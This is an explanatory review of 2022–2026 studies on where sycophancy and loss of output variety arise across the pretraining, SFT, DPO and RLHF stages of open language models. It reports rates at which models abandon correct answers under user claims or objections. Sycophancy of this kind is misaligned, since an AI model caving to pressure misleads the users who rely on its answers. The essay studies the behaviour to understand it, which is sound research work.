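If human feedback caused sycophancy, base models should not show it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting results on this point. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models that year, the models were at most very slightly sycophantic. Clear agreement with the user appeared only in later models that had been instruction-tuned.

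Yao and colleagues suspected that part of the conflict came from counting only how often answers change. A model may keep its answer because it gives the user's claim little weight, or because it was very sure of the answer to begin with. They therefore measured two quantities on multiple-choice questions:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{model's answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap without the claim} - \text{gap with the claim}$$

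The gap is the lead of the model's original answer, and the push is how much of that lead a claim such as "I think the answer is B" removes. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In this invented example, the same push changes one answer but not the other:

| Probability of correct answer | Probability of suggested answer | Gap | Push | New gap | Flip? |
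|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.50 | −0.40 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.55 | 1.50 | 3.05 | No |

They tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages:

- OLMo 2 7B after pretraining, SFT, DPO and its final stage
- Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned
- Tülu 3 8B after SFT, DPO and its final stage, all trained from the Llama base model
- Qwen2.5 7B, base and instruction-tuned
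- Mistral 7B, base and instruction-tuned

Each model answered questions from four datasets with and without an added claim. The researchers varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly the claim was worded. To measure push, they took questions that the model answered correctly without a claim and added a claim for a wrong answer.

Post-training increased the median lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. The post-trained models therefore tended to flip less often than their base models when the claim was in the prompt, even though the claim pushed them no less. Counting only flips would make it look as if post-training had made these models less sycophantic.

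### Deference before post-training

Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others. A claim from a professor in the field generally moved the model's answer more than the same claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the larger effect before and after post-training. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore doesn't originate in RLHF. Post-training did increase the difference in effect between the strongest and weakest claims several-fold in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but the difference stayed about the same in the Llama lineage.

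The agreement in 196 of 200 cases is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose comparisons that mattered for their argument, and three of the ten only checked whether a claim had more effect than a bare mention, such as "One of the listed options is B." That sentence doesn't endorse any answer, but its push was 50% to 100% as large as the professor's. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a bare mention, and the professor or the user added only about one unit of push. Much of what looks like deference in a base model may therefore be a tendency to repeat a letter it has just read.

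Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument and worked examples with wrong answers. The table covers question pairs in which the model answered correctly without the cue and, with it, either kept its answer or switched to the suggested one. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

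| Family | Base: usable pairs | Base: switched | Instruction-tuned: usable pairs | Instruction-tuned: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | 0.3% | 12,686 | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 1.6% | 16,458 | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 6.6% | 11,290 | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,707 | 7.6% | 11,046 | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 | 54.4% | 15,583 | 23.6% |

In four of the five families, the base model hardly ever switched. Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its instruction-tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, but they couldn't test whether this caused the difference.

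The different cues don't fully explain the conflict with Yao and colleagues. Even when the cue was a plain suggestion such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", the Llama base model switched in only 2 of 412 usable pairs, compared with 34% for the instruction-tuned model. The format may matter more. The base model may have struggled to answer at all in Gupta and colleagues' format, where it had only a quarter as many usable pairs as the instruction-tuned model, although the two scored almost equally on MMLU in Yao and colleagues' format (64% and 67%). A model that always chose "A" would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never switch.

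For each cue, Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separated cases where the model switched from cases where it didn't. Subtracting this direction from the activations of the instruction-tuned models corrected 7–20% of the errors the cues had caused, while random directions corrected less than 5%. The base models had only weak traces of these directions. The clearest was for explicit suggestions, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models respond a little to such suggestions.

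In contrast, according to Yao and colleagues, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a direction for sycophancy very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, and it remained unchanged in the post-trained model. The two results are compatible if a general sycophantic persona and a tendency to follow hints are different things. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they are different. Telling OLMo 3 that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 16 points when it was told that it yielded to social pressure and changed disputed answers.

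A larger comparison supports the distinction between firmness and influence. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They found that instruction tuning reduced flips mainly by increasing the model's initial preference for the truth. Large instruction-tuned models were usually more robust than their base versions, but small ones could be less robust. Studies that test models of different sizes could therefore produce different results on whether post-training helps, even if they measure flips the same way.

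The kind of pressure made a large difference too. On average, answers flipped 55% of the time when a claim came from an expert, 47% when it came from a very confident user, and 17% when it came from a very unsure user. Prompts that mentioned who the user was, or offered a reward without favoring an answer, flipped fewer than 1%. De Marez and colleagues conclude that endorsing a wrong answer causes the flips. But those control prompts didn't name an answer, so they can't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of merely mentioning it, which Yao and colleagues found to be substantial.

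### Giving in to an objection

The results differ when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They could measure this in only three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter. They grouped the questions into fifths by the size of the gap.

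The base models usually kept their answers. When answers were grouped by how firmly the model held them, the base models abandoned almost none of the firmest and at most 20% of any other group, except Qwen2.5's two least firm groups. The final versions of the post-trained models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest. Every post-trained model whose base model could be measured gave in more than its base model on answers held equally firmly. Putting the base models in a chat format didn't create the behavior.

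In the Tülu lineage, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO reduced the rate. Tülu 3 had no preference optimization before SFT, so its own preference training can't have introduced the behavior. RLHF could still have had an indirect influence if the SFT data included responses from models trained with it. In OLMo 2, by contrast, the rate rose from the SFT model to the DPO model and again to the final model.

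Yao and colleagues argue that this behavior comes from post-training and does not amplify a tendency already in the base models. The evidence is good for objections that don't name an alternative, though base models sometimes switched in those cases too. It is weaker for objections that do name one. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", Llama's base model switched on about half the questions, however firmly it had held its answer. Base models were also less resistant on a dataset with only two options per question, where rejecting one option implies the other.

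Naming an alternative also had a much larger effect on post-trained models when it came as a reply to their own answer. They adopted the wrong answer on 61–100% of questions when "I think the answer is B" followed their answer, compared with 12–52% when it came before the question. All three post-trained OLMo 2 models switched on all their firmest answers. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned model switched on only about a quarter of its own and resisted better than its base model, so post-training doesn't necessarily make a model give in regardless of how sure it is.

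These experiments used multiple-choice questions that the models answered with one letter, and conversations with only two turns. A model that writes out its reasoning might defend its answer better, or might reason its way to the user's answer. The main experiments covered models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In tests of Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion, post-training still made models much firmer, and claims in the prompt still swayed the larger models. Those tests didn't establish whether large base models also resist objections in conversation.

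In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers. Gemma 3 4B changed 40.7% of its correct answers to incorrect ones, and Llama 3.2 3B changed 51.7%. "Base" in the paper's results means a model without any intervention on its activations. The figures therefore don't show that pretrained models give in to objections, so they aren't a counterexample to the RLHF explanation, although Yao and colleagues cite them as results for base models.

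Genadi and colleagues reduced the rates to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama by changing the output of selected attention heads. These heads attended unusually strongly to the user's expression of doubt. The reduction shows that the finished models rely partly on these heads when they give in, but not that attention originally caused the habit. Gemma abandoned a correct answer on 21% of all questions but corrected a wrong one on 11%, so training it never to change its answer would also remove useful corrections.

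### Preference training without human raters

Blank and colleagues found that preference optimization can increase sycophancy even when no human has rated the responses. They challenged models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. Only about 7% of the questions in the full test qualified, so these were probably easy questions with answers that were hard to change. That may help explain why their sycophancy rates are lower than those of Genadi and colleagues. The table shows how often models gave up correct answers, averaged over 11 objections that named no alternative answer and 6 that named a wrong one.

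| Model and kind of objection | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

The rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to objections more than doubled at DPO, but only when the objection named no alternative answer. When the objection named a wrong answer, the model already gave in almost every time after SFT. Whether DPO or an earlier stage appears responsible therefore depends on which kind of objection is tested. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic at DPO on both measures, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' results for bare objections.

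To find out why OLMo 3 changed, Blank and colleagues examined its preference pairs. In about half of them, Qwen3 32B had written the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, because the developers assumed the larger model's responses would be better. The larger model gave in to 13.6% of objections that named no alternative, and the smaller one to 0.6%. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in to 38.1% (35% in the paper's text). When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

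This is close to a matched swap, but the reversed training also damaged the model. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original pairs, and it often failed to answer with a letter. That makes the results from other teacher combinations important. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The effect also grew with the amount of data, from 14.3% after training on 10,000 random pairs to 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000.

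The effect also appeared in Tülu. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in Tülu's preference data with responses from the same two Qwen models, keeping the prompts and starting model unchanged, the sycophancy rate after DPO was 27.0% instead of 7.0%. The original responses came from a larger pool of models, and GPT chose the better ones. The choice of teacher models can therefore determine whether DPO increases or reduces sycophancy, at least for objections that name no alternative.

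To test whether the contrast between preferred and rejected responses mattered, the researchers used SFT to train OLMo 3 on the preferred responses alone. This raised the rate only to 21.3%. Six other methods that use both preferred and rejected responses produced rates of 32–45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. The effect also doesn't require a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, since DPO uses neither.

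The preferred responses in OLMo's data did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones, which counts against the standard account. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did little to reduce it.

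Blank and colleagues conclude that the habit passes from the teachers to the student through many small differences in ordinary responses, but they don't identify those differences. Qwen3 0.6B also gave in to 59.1% of objections that named a wrong answer, so the student may have learned how a larger model reacts to objections that only express doubt, rather than a general willingness to please. The results show that preference optimization can make a model more sycophantic without any preference for agreement in the data. They don't refute Sharma and colleagues' account for models trained on human ratings, because a rule or GPT-4.1 chose the preferred responses in OLMo's data.

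## Does RLHF make outputs less varied?

Both RLHF and SFT can make a model's outputs less varied, and in some models SFT removes most of the variety. The popular belief that RLHF is the cause comes largely from a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

### A model that never had RLHF

In 2022, a widely read post on the forum LessWrong described odd behavior in text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to developers. For example, the model strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post's title attributed this "mode collapse" to RLHF.

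It was easy to assume that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF, because OpenAI had published a paper on training its InstructGPT models that way and offered text-davinci-002 as one of them. A side note on OpenAI's website said that the models it offered came from a slightly different method, but few people noticed it. The author discussed the effects of "RLHF" on this model with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected. After learning of the mistake, the author published a correction and removed "due to RLHF" from the title. OpenAI then explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top score.

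RLHF could still have been an indirect cause. The top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, SFT on their outputs could have made the new model's outputs less varied too.

A follow-up post from the AI company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not collapse onto 97. The post measured how widely each model spread its probability over the possible numbers, using entropy:

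$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if a model always picks the same number, and about 6.7 if it picks all 101 numbers equally often. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other two models. Another supposed symptom was a story that kept ending with a character walking out of an argument about the rights of machines. That ending appeared in 6 of 10 continuations by davinci, an older model without post-training.

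A commenter objected that next-token entropy can miss the sameness that readers notice. OpenAI researchers had once used reinforcement learning to make a model's text more positive, and they took it so far that every story turned into a wedding party. Such a model might have as much next-token entropy as any other and still end every story at a wedding. The same commenter found poems by text-davinci-003 far more alike than those by text-davinci-002.

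The correction did not change the observations of text-davinci-002, and the wedding parties did come from reinforcement learning. But one model's behavior could not show that RLHF was the cause, especially when nobody had checked how OpenAI trained that model.

### A controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models whose training they knew. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and used existing LLaMA models for instruction following. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the responses differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another.

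RLHF models gave much less varied responses to the same prompt than SFT models did. Across different prompts, the difference was smaller and appeared on only some measures. Although their responses were less varied, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

The result depended on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following. One possible reason is that the SFT model for that task had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, and may have picked up its narrowness before RLHF began. The comparison also started from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

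### Do raters prefer conventional text?

*Verbalized Sampling* traces the loss of variety to the raters. According to this account, people prefer familiar, predictable text, so their judgments favor conventional responses even when unusual ones are equally good. The paper calls this typicality bias and models the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

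Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is how good the response really is, π<sub>ref</sub> is the base model's probability for it, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters reward predictable text for being predictable. Putting this reward into the solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

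Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 66%. If α is five times β, γ is 6 and the share rises to 95%. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most when many answers are equally good.

To estimate α, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. But equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable. The estimates also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so we can't use them to determine how large γ is in practice.

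The paper's remedy is to ask a model for several responses along with their probabilities. This made creative writing much more varied than ordinary prompts did, but just asking for a list achieved much of the gain. The scores below measure differences in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
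| List of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The improvement from using a list prompt shows that finished models can still produce more variety than they usually do. But a list prompt might help whatever caused the loss of variety, so the improvement is not evidence that typicality bias caused it.

### Does reinforcement learning aim for a single answer?

Even without biased raters, the RLHF objective may favor a narrow set of answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would do if training solved that objective perfectly. For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities would be

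$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the higher-reward response becomes about 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, it becomes only about 7 times as likely. The Conjecture post argued that the penalty for moving away from the starting model should protect variety in RLHF. The formula shows that this depends on how strong the penalty is compared with the differences in reward.

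If two responses earn the same reward, the second factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. A correct answer that was 15 times as likely as another correct answer stays 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every good answer to be likely. But the imbalance was already in the base model, and reinforcement learning only failed to correct it.

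They also propose a fix that keeps the algorithm but changes the reward. It adds a bonus for good answers that are unlikely under the starting model, just large enough to make all good answers equally likely in the ideal solution. In their experiments, this improved both quality and variety. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to cause collapse if the reward is designed to prevent it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that maximizing the average reward makes collapse inevitable. In their simplified model without a penalty, the probabilities of outcomes *i* and *j* change during training according to

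$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *a* is how far an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. If two outcomes have equal, above-average rewards, the more common one gets the larger push and pulls further ahead. However, the push weakens as poor outcomes disappear, because the average then approaches the reward of the good ones. The theorem also doesn't say how far the process goes in a typical training run, which stops long before any limit.

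### Which stage removes the variety?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through three kinds of post-training. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. The Think models learned to reason in writing before answering, the Instruct models answered directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in how varied the responses were in meaning, in percentage points, with the base model's level set at 100%.

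| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages and ended up with about the same variety, but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. The Think data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Their explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in content and format. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT model and restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost. A cleaner test would vary only the number of teachers.

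As with text-davinci-002, it is unclear which training method made the outputs less varied. DeepSeek-R1, one of the teacher models, was trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made the Think data less varied. Researchers who measured only the student model would attribute the resulting loss of variety to SFT.

The RL-Zero models trained without a penalty and kept almost all their variety, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues. But their training may have been too light to cause much collapse, since they also improved little. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they answered 50–61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In the Instruct models, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems.

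By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning. DPO thus had a large effect in Liu's study and in OLMo's Instruct models, but hardly any in the Think models, which already had little variety before DPO. Sycophancy also appeared at different stages in different models.

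### Wording, meaning and mistakes

The answer also depends on what researchers count as variety. When OLMo's Think models wrote stories, their score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied. Although the stories became more alike in meaning, an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

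Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a math problem, learning the right one makes its responses more alike. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% of the loss remained. On math, 57–64% remained. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, which suggests that much of the apparent collapse on programming tasks comes from models giving fewer wrong answers.

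### When more training data helps, and when it hurts

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that more SFT examples made a model's stories less varied in features such as genre, location and main character. But Skobelev and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data brought models closer to human levels of variety. Both results make sense if SFT moves a model toward the variety of its training data. Springer and colleagues used instruction data that covered a narrower range than the pretraining data, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many different people.

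Springer and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what SFT could teach. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic and other content before the text. During SFT, they included such descriptions but did not train the model to predict them. The model could then learn how to respond while its choice of subject stayed closer to pretraining. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and the model trained with ordinary SFT. Since both methods used SFT, the loss of variety came largely from teaching the model which subjects to choose.

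Skobelev and colleagues also showed that models can be too varied. They measured how often two independent responses to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the rate among people:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the model's responses that give answer *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people's responses that do. If people choose equally among four answers and a model chooses them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, *R* is 0.52/0.25, or about 2.1. A value above 1 means the model's answers vary too little compared with people's, and a value below 1 means they vary too much.

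Before fine-tuning on human responses, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on social surveys. On programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. At least one model's programs were less alike than the human-written ones, but some of that variety may have come from faulty programs, since the human solutions were all correct. The fine-tuning moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

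One-sided data can narrow a model's answers whether it is trained with SFT, DPO or RLHF. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of questions about values, such as individualism against collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another. With all three methods, the favored side increasingly dominated the model's answers, and the model got worse at arguing for the other side even when told to. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made this worse. When the models failed to argue for the requested side, they usually could no longer tell which answer expressed it. Training them only to recognize the two views restored much of their ability to argue for either, but their default answers stayed mostly one-sided.
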